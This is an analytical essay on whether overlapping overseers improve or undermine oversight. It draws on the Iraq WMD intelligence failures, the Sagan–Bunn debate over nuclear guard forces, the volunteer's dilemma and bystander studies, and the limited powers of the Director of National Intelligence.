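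The Niger reports show the difference between noticing a problem and acting on it. In October 2002, State Department analysts told other agencies that they seriously doubted the documents describing the uranium deal. CIA analysts did not obtain copies until months later, and the agency kept answering policymakers' questions without mentioning the doubts. In January 2003, President Bush referred to Iraq's alleged search for African uranium in his State of the Union address. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, immediately recognised the documents as forgeries when it received them.

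Nobody was responsible for resolving the dispute over the tubes, also a failure of coordination. The Commission considered the dispute largely technical, with critical facts that "were known or knowable", yet it was still unsettled when the war began. The CIA told senior policymakers that other agencies disagreed, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story. Separate offices had kept the right answer available, but nobody made the agencies test the two explanations properly and settle on one.

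A single agency would probably have done worse on Iraq's aluminum tubes, since the CIA's view would have gone forward unopposed. This is good evidence for keeping separate analysts but weaker evidence for adding more, because several of the offices that joined the majority added little independent checking.

### Competition and expertise

When agencies compete, officials can compare their reports. An official who receives only one report may have no way to judge it, but if a second report contradicts it, at least one of them must be wrong. Acquisition Talk makes a similar point about space launches. The Defense Department was paying its established supplier an average of more than $400 million per launch, and it did not learn that a launch could cost under $100 million until a competitor, SpaceX, built its own rocket.

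James Clapper defended overlapping analysis in 2010, at the Senate hearing on his nomination as Director of National Intelligence. "One man's duplication is another man's competitive analysis," he said (Weekly Standard, 2010). He accepted that the agencies should streamline their databases. This distinction is sensible because two analysts who reach different conclusions from the same records may expose a mistake, while incompatible databases mostly make the records harder to find.

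Overlap can also preserve specialised knowledge. The Energy Department knew about centrifuges from its other nuclear work, which an office devoted only to Iraq might not have done. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran argues that congressional committees with overlapping responsibilities cause much of the duplication in federal programmes, but also help legislators specialise and give Congress better information. Removing the overlap could therefore mean losing some of the expertise.

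But specialists need checking too. The CIA deferred to the Army's rocket experts on the point they had got wrong. The Energy Department could contradict the Army's experts because its own analysts had also studied the rocket, although rockets were not their main subject. If each department had stayed strictly within its own field, the Army's mistake would have been harder to find.

### Pressure and capture

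Overlap can also guard against overseers who do not want to find a problem. One reason for this is capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of the body it is supposed to watch. If there are several separate overseers, anyone who wants to bury a finding has to win over all of them instead of just one. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, analysed this kind of problem with a game-theoretic model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may have different goals from the official who assigns the task. In that setting, a second agency can guard against an unwilling agency as well as a mistaken one.

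The Iraq case offers only mixed support. The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts, who all said that such pressure had not changed their judgements. It also found that they worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom" (quoted by the Arms Control Association). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) criticised the Commission for not even mentioning contrary claims.

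An Energy Department analyst who took part in the meetings on the estimate denied any direct or indirect pressure, but also told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. This reluctance affected one of the two departments that had been right about the tubes.

The State Department's analysts held out, which suggests that separate offices give some protection. But both departments belonged to the same administration, so a president's known wishes could influence both at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not answer to that president, and it rejected both the centrifuge theory and the Niger documents. Overseers probably resist pressure best when different people appoint, fund and can dismiss them.

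### When duplication is worth its cost

The obvious objection to overlap is waste. Doran cites a 2011 count by Congress's auditors, which found 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality and 47 for employment and job training. He argues that such overlap usually builds up by accident, as each committee creates and protects programmes within its own territory, and that Congress seldom chooses it for its own sake. The existence of several agencies is therefore no evidence that anyone designed them to back each other up.

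*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) separates four arrangements that people call redundant, based on whether the units doing the work are identical and whether the government needs only the best result or can use all the results.

| Arrangement | Units | Results the government uses | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True redundancy | Identical | The best one | Parallel communication lines |
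| Expanded capacity | Identical | All of them | More US armoured divisions in the Second World War |
| Mission overlap | Different | The best one | US nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles |
| Portfolio diversification | Different | All of them | German fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns |

Overlapping overseers are usually a case of mission overlap, because they work in different ways and it may be enough for one of them to catch a problem. Two offices that use the same test on the same data are closer to true redundancy. Having both protects against one office running the test carelessly, but not against flaws in the test itself.

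Blanken and Lepore also describe duplication that mainly serves the organisations involved. In the 1950s the US Air Force and Army each developed a medium-range missile, Thor and Jupiter, which one general described as "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Agencies that want larger budgets, contractors that want sales and politicians who want jobs for their districts can all defend an unnecessary programme as a backup.

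A rough calculation helps separate useful overlap from waste. The value of adding overseer B to overseer A is the chance that a failure occurs, times the chance that A misses it, times the chance that B catches what A missed, times the harm avoided. Suppose a failure that would cost $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and A misses 20 percent of such failures. If B catches 40 percent of what A misses, B is worth $8 million a year. If B merely repeats A's work and catches 5 percent of what A misses, it is worth $1 million a year.

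The calculation favours overlap when a failure would be very harmful, when the existing overseer often misses things, and when the new one would look at different evidence or use different methods. It also has to include burdens that do not appear in B's budget, such as false alarms and the time others spend answering its questions. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, a study of public-private partnerships in China by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that overlapping agencies raised contractors' compliance costs.

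Scarce expertise is the most serious practical limit on overlap, as the 9/11 Commission recognised when it objected to having so many separate terrorism units. Suppose that one good team misses 20 percent of failures, and that splitting it in two leaves each half missing 40 percent. If the halves' misses are independent, 16 percent of failures get past both, a small improvement. If one half misses 60 percent of what the other misses, 24 percent get past both, and the government would have done better to keep the team together.

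These calculations also assume that A works just as hard after B arrives, an assumption that the political scientist Scott Sagan has challenged.

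## The case that more overseers can mean less safety

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites in case terrorists attacked those next. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could increase the danger, even though it was the simplest and most tempting solution.

Sagan described three ways this could happen. An extra component can cause a common-mode failure. Guards can fall into diffusion of responsibility, which he calls social shirking. Managers who feel safer can also overcompensate by taking bigger risks.

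### Engines, guards and risky projects

Sagan illustrated common-mode failure with aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will explode and bring down the plane. His other example was bodyguards, according to Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe*. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who secretly works for terrorists.

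This is worse than what happened on Ariane 5, where the backup computer was useless but did no harm. Suppose each guard has a 25 percent chance of failing to stop an attack, independently of the others, and a 1 percent chance of being an insider who can disable the whole force. An attack succeeds about 26 percent of the time against one guard, 8 percent against two and 4 percent against four. Each guard beyond the fourth makes the site less safe. With ten, an attack succeeds almost 10 percent of the time, nearly always because of an insider.

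To illustrate shirking, Sagan imagined that a lone guard would be 75 percent effective, and that each extra guard would make all of them 15 percentage points less effective. Two guards would then be 60 percent effective each, and six would be useless. He thought even elite military units could shirk.

NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of upside-down switches, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) suspected that the reviewers had shirked, missing the problem partly because there were so many of them. That is a guess, since nobody knows whether a smaller group would have found it.

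Managers who believe their sites are secure may overcompensate by running them harder or opening new ones, and then need more guards to protect them. Norman compares this to people driving faster once they have seat belts. A regulator would overcompensate in the same way if it approved a riskier project because two other agencies would also review it.

### Bunn's reply

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004). He agreed that guards affect each other's performance and added other reasons why a bigger force might be worse. A site might make its existing guards work longer hours, hire new ones without proper background checks, or hold down pay to cover the cost. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some US nuclear power plants after 2001.

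But Sagan had not shown that adding guards would actually make any particular site less safe, and he had not recommended against it. Nobody had published data on how strong these effects were. Bunn showed how much the answer depends on the assumptions by comparing Sagan's version of shirking with three others:

- **Smaller losses.** Each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, instead of 15 percentage points.
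- **Much smaller losses.** Each new guard reduces it by only 5 percent of its current level.
- **Gains, then losses.** A lone guard at a large site is only 10 percent effective, but each new guard makes everyone 20 percent better until there are ten. After that, each one makes everyone 5 percent worse.

The table gives the chance that the force stops an attack if one effective guard is enough.

| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Smaller losses | Much smaller losses | Gains, then losses |
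|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Bunn thought proportional losses were more plausible than Sagan's, because many facilities have large guard forces and the people running them evidently do not think a handful of guards is too many. This is a reasonable argument against a total collapse at six guards, but it does not rule out a gradual decline, which managers might not notice.

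Bunn also had reasons to think that guards might do better in larger groups. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run away from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they thought they could win. With a larger force, a plant can also require two people to be present for any critical task, so that one insider cannot act alone. And against three attackers, one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but would probably make little difference in a force of twenty. Here Bunn rejects the assumption in the calculation above that a single insider could disable a force of any size.

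Bunn proposed comparing how well guard forces of different sizes perform in exercises where mock attackers try to break into a site, using equipment similar to laser tag. But the guards know when a test is happening, so they are probably less likely to shirk than on an ordinary night. Bunn wanted independent teams to design the exercises because guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirked.

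The exchange started years of discussion between the two men about insider threats, Sagan recalled in *Insider Threats* (2017), a transcript from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan reported that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

### Simulating a guard force

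In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two, common-mode failure and social shirking. In the simulation, only common-mode failure made security fall as managers added guards. Social shirking meant that some guards were wasted, and it worsened common-mode failure. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire on its own, but it left the system more vulnerable to one.

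An earlier conference version by Ghaffarzadegan sets out the equations. The managers need ten guards but start with eight, and keep hiring as long as they think security is too low. Without any of Sagan's mechanisms, this works. In the common-mode version, the managers can properly supervise only ten guards, and terrorists find it much easier to infiltrate a larger force. Security improves at first but falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes infiltration easier still.

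In the shirking version, guards are 70 percent effective when the force is 20 percent larger than necessary, and 55 percent effective when it is at least twice as large as necessary. If ten fully effective guards are needed, twelve guards do the work of 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten. But because effectiveness never falls below 55 percent, the managers can eventually make up the shortfall by hiring more guards. Ghaffarzadegan notes that other assumptions give the same pattern as long as effectiveness does not fall towards zero. In Sagan's example it reaches zero, so the finding that shirking alone does not backfire depends partly on how the simulation represents shirking.

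Overcompensation happens when managers who feel secure open more facilities and use up their safety margin. Eventually, even terrorists who were weak at the start become a serious threat.

The simulation also suggests a remedy, since security reached the target and stayed near it when managers increased their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more. Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation because real data on security are hard to get, so the results show how the mechanisms could interact but not how common they are. He also cites Yellman, who thought Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis, who questioned whether extra guards count as redundancy, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job.

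Overseers also pose an insider threat, though a less direct one. Few inspectors are saboteurs, but each additional office with access to secrets is another place from which someone could steal them.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Shirking can be rational even when everyone wants the job done, as the neighbours with the gas leak do.

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) turned this problem into a game, which he connected to diffusion of responsibility. Each of n players decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one acts, everyone gets a benefit b, and each player who acts loses a smaller amount c. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing.

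Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the solution in which every player acts with the same probability, p:

1. A player who acts gets b − c for certain.
2. A player who holds back gets b unless all the others hold back too. The chance that they all do is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the player can expect b × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹].
3. For players to be willing to choose at random, the two options must be equally good. This means that (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.
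4. Each player therefore holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If the cost of acting is a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts is 1 percent with two bodies, 5.6 percent with five and 7.7 percent with ten. A single body would always act, because the benefit is greater than the cost. Adding bodies makes inaction more likely, but the chance never rises above the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b), which is 10 percent here.

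This limit can be high even when the danger is enormous, because b is the benefit to the agency that has to decide, which can be much smaller than the benefit to the public. An agency that raises a false alarm may lose money, allies and credibility, while one that prevents a disaster may get little credit because nothing happened. If an agency's loss from acting is half of b, the chance that nobody acts is 25 percent with two agencies and 46 percent with ten.

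The calculation assumes that each body can do the job alone, that all have the same costs and benefits, that they cannot communicate, and that none has been named the owner. There are other solutions in which exactly one body acts and the rest correctly rely on it, so the job always gets done without duplication. The bodies have no way to agree on which one should act, but an official who can name an owner could decide for them.

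People do better in experiments than the formula predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8. In groups of three, somebody volunteered 67 percent of the time at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher one. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, though the formula predicts only about a 52 percent chance of that for groups of 15, even at the lower cost. In those larger groups, several people often paid when one would have been enough.

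Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, but around two-thirds of those found one only in the last moments. Waiting for someone else to act can therefore delay a response even when somebody eventually does, which matters if a warning is urgent.

Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave everyone in a group $10 except one unlucky member, whom any of the others could help by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15 and 36 percent of people volunteered at the first possible moment, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had helped. When helping cost $1, this recognition raised the share from 22 to 36 percent. If one helper is enough, a few eager volunteers can solve the problem.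 An agency that wants more jurisdiction might behave like these volunteers, at least on matters that bring it credit.

### Ting's model of agencies

The players in Diekmann's model all want the same outcome, but government agencies often want different ones. Ting's model allows for such differences, which is why it shows that a second agency can guard against one that is unwilling to act.

An extra agency helps less if at least one existing agency already wants roughly what the political leader assigning the task wants. Several agencies may then achieve less than one, because each can leave the work to the others. Ting also finds that a second agency can be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from the first, since the threat of losing the task may be enough to make an agency do it.

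The value of adding a second oversight agency depends on what is wrong with the existing one. A second agency makes sense if the first is captured or unwilling to act, especially if nobody can replace it. If the first is willing but short of staff, a second may give it a reason to do less, and the money might be better spent on hiring more staff for the first.

### A seizure over the intercom

The best-known evidence of diffusion of responsibility comes from an experiment with students in New York. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané ran it to explain a newspaper report that 38 people had watched a murder in 1964 without calling the police. Later research found no evidence that so many people had stood by, but the story had already inspired a field of study.

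Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put 72 students in separate rooms, supposedly to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker said he was prone to seizures, and later seemed to have one and begged for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out what anyone else was doing.

Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the victim's voice cut off. The share fell to 62 percent among those who thought there was one other listener, and to 31 percent among those who thought there were four others. The average response time rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. The smallest and largest group sizes were each tested with only 13 students, but the difference was too large to be likely by chance.

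The students who did not report the seizure were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students who thought others were listening said this had not affected them, although the results showed that it had. If officials are similar, asking them whether they rely on other agencies will reveal little.

But a victim needs only one person to help. If five listeners each have a 31 percent chance of helping, and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 percent. With two listeners at 62 percent each, it is 86 percent. Both are close to the 85 percent for a single listener, so the extra people roughly made up for each person's lower willingness to help, but not for the delay. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds, a victim with one listener had about a 50 percent chance of having received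 help, while a victim with five had none. They never tested real groups, so these figures depend on the listeners acting independently.

### Fights on camera

Bystanders usually do help in real public conflicts. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) examined 219 surveillance videos of conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, for example by calming an aggressor, pulling people apart or comforting a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present at each conflict, and nearly four of them intervened.

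Each additional bystander was associated with 10 percent higher odds that somebody would help. This does not contradict the intercom experiment, because each person could be less likely to help in a larger crowd even if the crowd as a whole is more likely to provide help. Philpot and colleagues did not test the likelihood that each person would help. They also cite Stalder's reanalysis of earlier experiments, which found that larger groups were more likely to provide help even when the bystanders could not see each other.

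The videos are limited evidence because they came from city centres with many bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking, and because the study could not show that larger crowds caused more intervention. Still, together with Stalder's reanalysis and the volunteer experiments, they make it hard to claim that adding people generally makes it less likely that anyone acts. There is better evidence that each person does less and that help may come later.

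### From bystanders to agencies

Agencies have advantages over bystanders. It is their job to act, they keep records, and they deal with each other repeatedly. They can meet and agree on who will handle a problem, which the students on the intercom could not do. An agency that does nothing may have to explain itself to Congress or an inspector general.

Overseers also have some disadvantages compared with bystanders to a street fight, who can easily see the fight and whether anyone has stepped in. Overseers often work with ambiguous and secret information, and may not know whether another agency has acted. Being able to talk does not help if people do not ask, as when an FBI analyst assumed in June 2001 that her CIA colleague would volunteer what he knew. Responsibility can also diffuse within each agency as well as between agencies, because a warning may have to pass through several people,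 any of whom can leave it to a colleague.

Research on groups suggests why some agencies would shirk more than others. Shepperd (1993), in *Productivity Loss in Performance Groups*, concluded that people do less when they see no value in contributing, think their contribution will not affect the result, or find contributing too burdensome. An inspector whose reports never lead to any action has good reason to stop trying, even if there are few other inspectors. Having fewer overseers would not fix that, but requiring someone to respond to each report might.

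## Where the three positions part

Arguments about redundancy often sound like disagreements of principle. Blanken and Lepore begin with opposing quotations from Donald Rumsfeld ("A person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense") and Frederick Kagan ("Redundancy is inherently a virtue in war"). Neither can be right in every case, because the value of a second overseer depends on facts people can check, such as how often the two overseers make the same mistakes and how often anyone acts on their warnings.

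A worked example shows which facts matter most. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real agency.

### Noticing

Suppose three checkers each miss 30 percent of dangers. If their misses are independent, the product rule used in the case for overlap implies that all three miss only 2.7 percent (0.3³), while a lone checker misses about eleven times as many.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as an assumption they all make. That cause hides 6 percent of dangers from everyone. Each checker misses another 24 percent for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide only by chance. The share that all three miss is then about 0.06 + 0.24³, or 7.4 percent. In general, if n checkers each miss a share q of dangers, and a fraction s of those misses has a shared cause, they all miss about sq + [(1 − s)q]ⁿ. (This is a slight simplification.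 The exact figure here is 7.6 percent, because each checker's other misses all fall among the remaining 94 percent of dangers.)

Adding checkers of the same kind shrinks only the second part of the formula. A fourth would lower the figure to 6.3 percent, and adding more could never lower it below 6 percent. But a fourth checker who missed 30 percent of dangers and did not share the assumption would lower it to about 2.2 percent.

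In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascades, in which one part's failure makes another part fail. The Iraq estimate had both kinds. The surprise of 1991 misled several agencies at once, and the Army's mistake about rockets spread to the CIA. Analysts with a different outlook can help counter a shared assumption. Having each office record its own judgement before it sees anyone else's may be enough to stop one office's mistake from spreading.

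Misses can also coincide because some dangers are harder to spot than others. Bunn similarly noted that a guard force that is highly effective against three attackers may be far too weak against ten. Suppose three-quarters of dangers are easy and each checker misses 10 percent of those, while the rest are hard and each checker misses 90 percent. Each checker still misses 30 percent overall, but about 18 percent of dangers now get past all three. Testing the checkers only on easy dangers would make them look almost perfect together, since only one in a thousand of those would get past all three.

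### How much shirking it takes

Checkers may also relax because they know that others are looking. But three independent checkers do worse than one diligent checker only if each one's miss rate more than doubles, from 30 percent to above about 67 percent, because 0.67³ is about 0.3. Even with Sagan's pessimistic numbers for nuclear guards, a guard force did worse than a lone guard only when it had at least five members.

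Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team whose members each decide how carefully to look for errors. Careful work is costly, but every member suffers a punishment if an error gets through. A new member makes this less likely, so the others relax. Whether the team as a whole does better depends on how quickly vigilance becomes expensive:

- If each halving of a checker's miss rate costs more effort than the last, a larger team misses fewer errors.
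- If each halving costs the same, the extra checking and the lost effort cancel out. Where one checker would miss 30 percent, three would each miss 67 percent, and the team would still miss 30 percent.
- If each halving costs less than the last, a larger team misses more errors.

It seems most likely that each further problem takes more effort to find, because a sensible checker starts with the checks that are easy and find the most. This favours overlap. But Cheng's team members each suffer the full punishment for a failure, while agencies can often share the blame or pass it on, which gives them more reason to relax.

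### Noticing and acting together

Noticing a danger does no good unless someone acts on it. The share of dangers that overseers deal with is the share they notice times the share of noticed dangers they act on.

Suppose a lone checker acts on 95 percent of the dangers it notices because it knows nobody else will. Suppose also that three checkers act on only 60 percent when no one owns their warnings, since each can leave the job to the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If a single owner were responsible for all the warnings, the rate would return to 95 percent.

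| Arrangement | Share noticed | Share of those acted on | Share dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 70% | 95% | 66.5% |
| Three independent checkers, no owner | 97.3% | 60% | 58% |
| Three checkers with a shared cause, no owner | 92.6% | 60% | 56% |
| Three checkers with a shared cause, one owner | 92.6% | 95% | 88% |
| Three independent checkers, one owner | 97.3% | 95% | 92% |

Without an owner, the three independent checkers notice far more dangers than the lone checker but deal with fewer. Supporters of overlap can therefore be right that it helps agencies notice more dangers, even if its critics are right that fewer get dealt with. Having an owner makes the biggest difference here, adding 34 percentage points, while removing the shared cause adds about four. But even without an owner, three independent checkers would deal with more dangers than the lone checker if they acted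 on more than 68 percent of what they noticed.

Diffusion of responsibility can arise because checkers are good at noticing dangers. When at least one of the three independent checkers notices a danger, at least two do about 81 percent of the time, so each has some reason to expect another to act. Ghaffarzadegan describes a related problem called pluralistic ignorance, in which people assume nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. Naming an owner may not solve this, because everyone else's calm may also reassure the owner.

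An owner can also make the other checkers less attentive, as happened when FBI agents outside New York lost interest in Bin Ladin cases. Suppose the owner is one of the three checkers and still misses 30 percent of dangers, but the other two now miss 60 percent each. Together they would notice 89 percent and deal with 85 percent, which is worse than 92 percent but much better than one checker alone.

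The US government separated analysing threats from acting on them when it set up its first terrorism analysis centre in 2003. According to the 9/11 Commission's *911 Report*, the Terrorist Threat Integration Center had the main responsibility for analysing terrorism, but the rules barred it from any oversight or operational authority. Better analysis could uncover more threats, but the centre had no power to make anyone deal with them.

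### The cost of false alarms

Three independent checkers, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent as in the case for overlap, raise at least one alarm in 14.3 percent of harmless cases. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover false alarms as well as misses, and used it to study NASA before and after the loss of the shuttle.

False alarms matter most when real dangers are rare. Suppose 10 cases in 1,000 are dangerous. One checker would catch seven of them and raise about 50 false alarms. Three checkers would catch almost ten but raise about 141 false alarms. Their owner would have to look into about 151 cases instead of 57 to find fewer than three more real dangers. If the extra work led the owner to act on less than 68 percent of the real dangers flagged, three checkers would deal with fewer dangers than one.

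If the owner waited for two of the three checkers to agree, as von Neumann's machines did, there would be only about seven false alarms, and the checkers would still catch nearly eight of the ten dangers. That is fewer false alarms and more dangers caught than with a single checker, provided the three are independent.

The 9/11 Commission also worried that duplicate terrorism units were putting extra demands on agencies that were already hard-pressed, such as the NSA.

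### Four questions for the evidence

Arithmetic alone cannot settle any of this. Bunn wrote of his own curves for guard forces, "From first principles alone, we have no basis for judging the answers." He also described how a model can hide the issue, using the example of ASSESS, a common program for designing security at nuclear sites. ASSESS simulated battles between guards and attackers using data from past military engagements. It did not explicitly model how guards affect each other's effectiveness, so adding guards predictably improved the results.

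The record of intelligence reform can help answer four questions about the numbers in the example. The table lists findings that would support each position.

| Question | For putting one body in charge | For overlap | Against adding overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a coordinator without control of money and staff unite agencies? | Agencies work together where the coordinator has real power, and not where it lacks it | Agencies work together without a coordinator, or the coordinator suppresses a dissent that was right | The coordinator's office becomes another place to leave work |
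| Does pooling information improve detection? | A central office finds threats that no agency could see in its own records | Separate offices catch threats that the central one missed | Extra offices produce more reports but few new findings |
| Do several holders of one warning act on it? | They usually act if someone has named an owner, but not otherwise | At least one of them usually acts in time | They act less often, or later, than a body that holds a warning alone |
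| How does a body behave when it answers to several overseers? | It plays them off against one another | It cannot hide from all of them what it hides from one | It spends its time answering them, or takes more risks because they have all approved |

Evidence about a weak coordinator is easy to misread. According to The American Interest's *Making Intelligence Reform Work* (2009), the old director led the agencies only "nominally". If the DNI also failed to unite them, supporters of central control could say Congress should have given the new director more power, while critics could say central control does not work. It is therefore most useful to compare matters on which the director controlled the money or the staff with those on which he had to persuade people.

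Researchers studying detection have to find out what an office added. A fusion center may report a hundred suspicious events that the FBI already knew about, or justify its budget by reporting a single new plot. Overlap between offices makes their contributions harder to judge. Ghaffarzadegan notes that engineers have trouble detecting a fault in one of several parallel parts while the system still works. Similarly, an office that rarely catches anything may look effective for years because others catch what it misses.

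It is hard to judge whether agencies that share a warning will act on it, mainly because the best-known cases are disasters. Official inquiries seldom examine a warning that two agencies received and one promptly dealt with, so famous failures cannot show how often shared warnings go unanswered. A body with sole charge of a case can also fail, as FBI headquarters did with Moussaoui. To show that sharing was the cause, researchers would need evidence that shared warnings went unanswered more often than similar warnings held by one agency, or that making someone responsible for a warning changed what people did.

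Evidence about multiple overseers has to include the behaviour of the agency they watch. Two inspectors may work hard and still achieve little if the agency gives each of them only part of the information. An agency may also behave better because it cannot predict which inspector will look. Overcompensation, in which managers take bigger risks after several approvals, is the hardest effect to see because the managers may not realise that the approvals influenced them. Carroll, whom Ghaffarzadegan cites, argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe.

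## Did a coordinator with limited powers unite the agencies?

Congress made the DNI responsible for the whole intelligence community but gave the director firm control over only the ODNI. To change anything else, a director had to persuade officials who answered to somebody else, or get the president to pressure them. The record since 2005 is therefore a good test of how much a coordinator can achieve without much control over other agencies' budgets and staff.

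Many of the people who built ODNI described it in a special issue of CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*, published in December 2024 for the twentieth anniversary of IRTPA. According to the foreword, the contributors are generally advocates of the act, no critics took part, and the issue contains little about the clashes between ODNI and the CIA. Their praise therefore needs some discounting, as do their complaints about weak powers, because it is more comfortable for them to blame the statute than their own management.

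### A compromise with the Pentagon

In the summer of 2004, John McLaughlin, the acting Director of Central Intelligence, worked out a proposal with Michael Hayden, head of the NSA, and James Clapper, head of the agency that interprets imagery. Their three agencies would move under the new director, who would have full authority over budgets and personnel. They thought the worst outcome would be a new director too weak to manage the intelligence community. McLaughlin sent the proposal to the White House, where it "gained no traction".

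Hayden's and Clapper's agencies belonged to the Defense Department, which had powerful defenders. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, recalls that Rumsfeld and Vice President Dick Cheney objected to the bill. Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, feared that a strong DNI would compromise the intelligence reaching troops in Iraq. On 20 November 2004, hours after the negotiators thought they had a deal, the House went home without voting because Hunter and another chairman objected.

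Senator Susan Collins, one of the four main negotiators, describes in the CIA special issue how they ended the deadlock on the night of 5 December. Her staff counsel suggested adding that the bill would "respect and not abrogate" the defence secretary's authority. Cheney took this wording to Hunter, who accepted it, and the House passed the bill two days later. Section 1018 of the final act also protected the statutory responsibilities of the other departments.

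The act gave the DNI more power than the old director had, but every power had a limit.

| Matter | What the DNI could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence budget | "Develop and determine" it | Department heads kept the final say over their own agencies' money |
| Military intelligence budgets | Take part in developing them | The defence secretary was in charge |
| Moving money | Shift funds to more urgent intelligence work | Taking $150 million or more, or at least 5 percent of a department's or agency's national intelligence money, in one year required the department head's consent |
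| Moving staff | Transfer people between agencies for up to two years | The DNI first had to develop procedures with the department heads |
| Appointments | Recommend a CIA director, and withhold agreement from a department's choice to run the NSA and some other agencies | The president could settle disagreements, and the DNI could not dismiss other agencies' staff |

The DNI's power to "determine" the budget was much stronger on paper than the old director's power to "facilitate" it. But Stephen Hadley, who became Bush's national security adviser in 2005, and Michael Allen, a White House aide at the time, write that the DNI had real budgetary authority only over the ODNI.

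Collins believed the four words took nothing away from the DNI. They removed none of the powers in the table, but in practice they gave department heads a ground for objecting whenever a director tried to use one. *Leadership Reflections on the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* (Hayden, McConnell and colleagues, 2024) explains that such objections could stall staff transfers and other decisions. Delay usually suits the department, because its people and money stay where they are until somebody settles the dispute.

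### Authority borrowed from the president

Michael McConnell, the second DNI, once told Bush that the DNI did not need to attend the president's intelligence briefing every morning. Bush replied that McConnell did need to be there, because "it's all about 'informal authority'". If other officials saw that McConnell was the first person into the Oval Office and the last to leave, they would respond to him accordingly.

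Presidential support overcame resistance at least once. McConnell's office wanted to update Executive Order 12333, a Reagan-era order that sets out how the intelligence agencies operate, but working-level officials resisted. An advisory board persuaded Bush that the update mattered. He called a meeting of the National Security Council and bluntly told its members that he wanted it done promptly. According to Hayden and colleagues, the resistance faded and Bush signed the new order.

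McConnell was also lucky in his colleagues. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, was by then defence secretary, and Hayden had moved from the ODNI to run the CIA. They and Hadley already knew one another and understood how the agencies worked. In the office's early days, by contrast, department heads, the CIA director and the DNI had "vied for ascendance". The law was the same in both periods, so the improvement came mainly from the people in the jobs, who could leave at any time.

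The DNI kept two of the old director's three jobs, advising the president and managing the intelligence community, and Hayden and colleagues say that each can feel like a full-time job. The briefings that kept McConnell close to the president and gave him his influence took time he could have spent on management.

Directors could also let the agencies help write the new rules. This made the agencies more willing to accept the rules, but it delayed the reforms and gave opponents more chances to challenge the DNI's authority.

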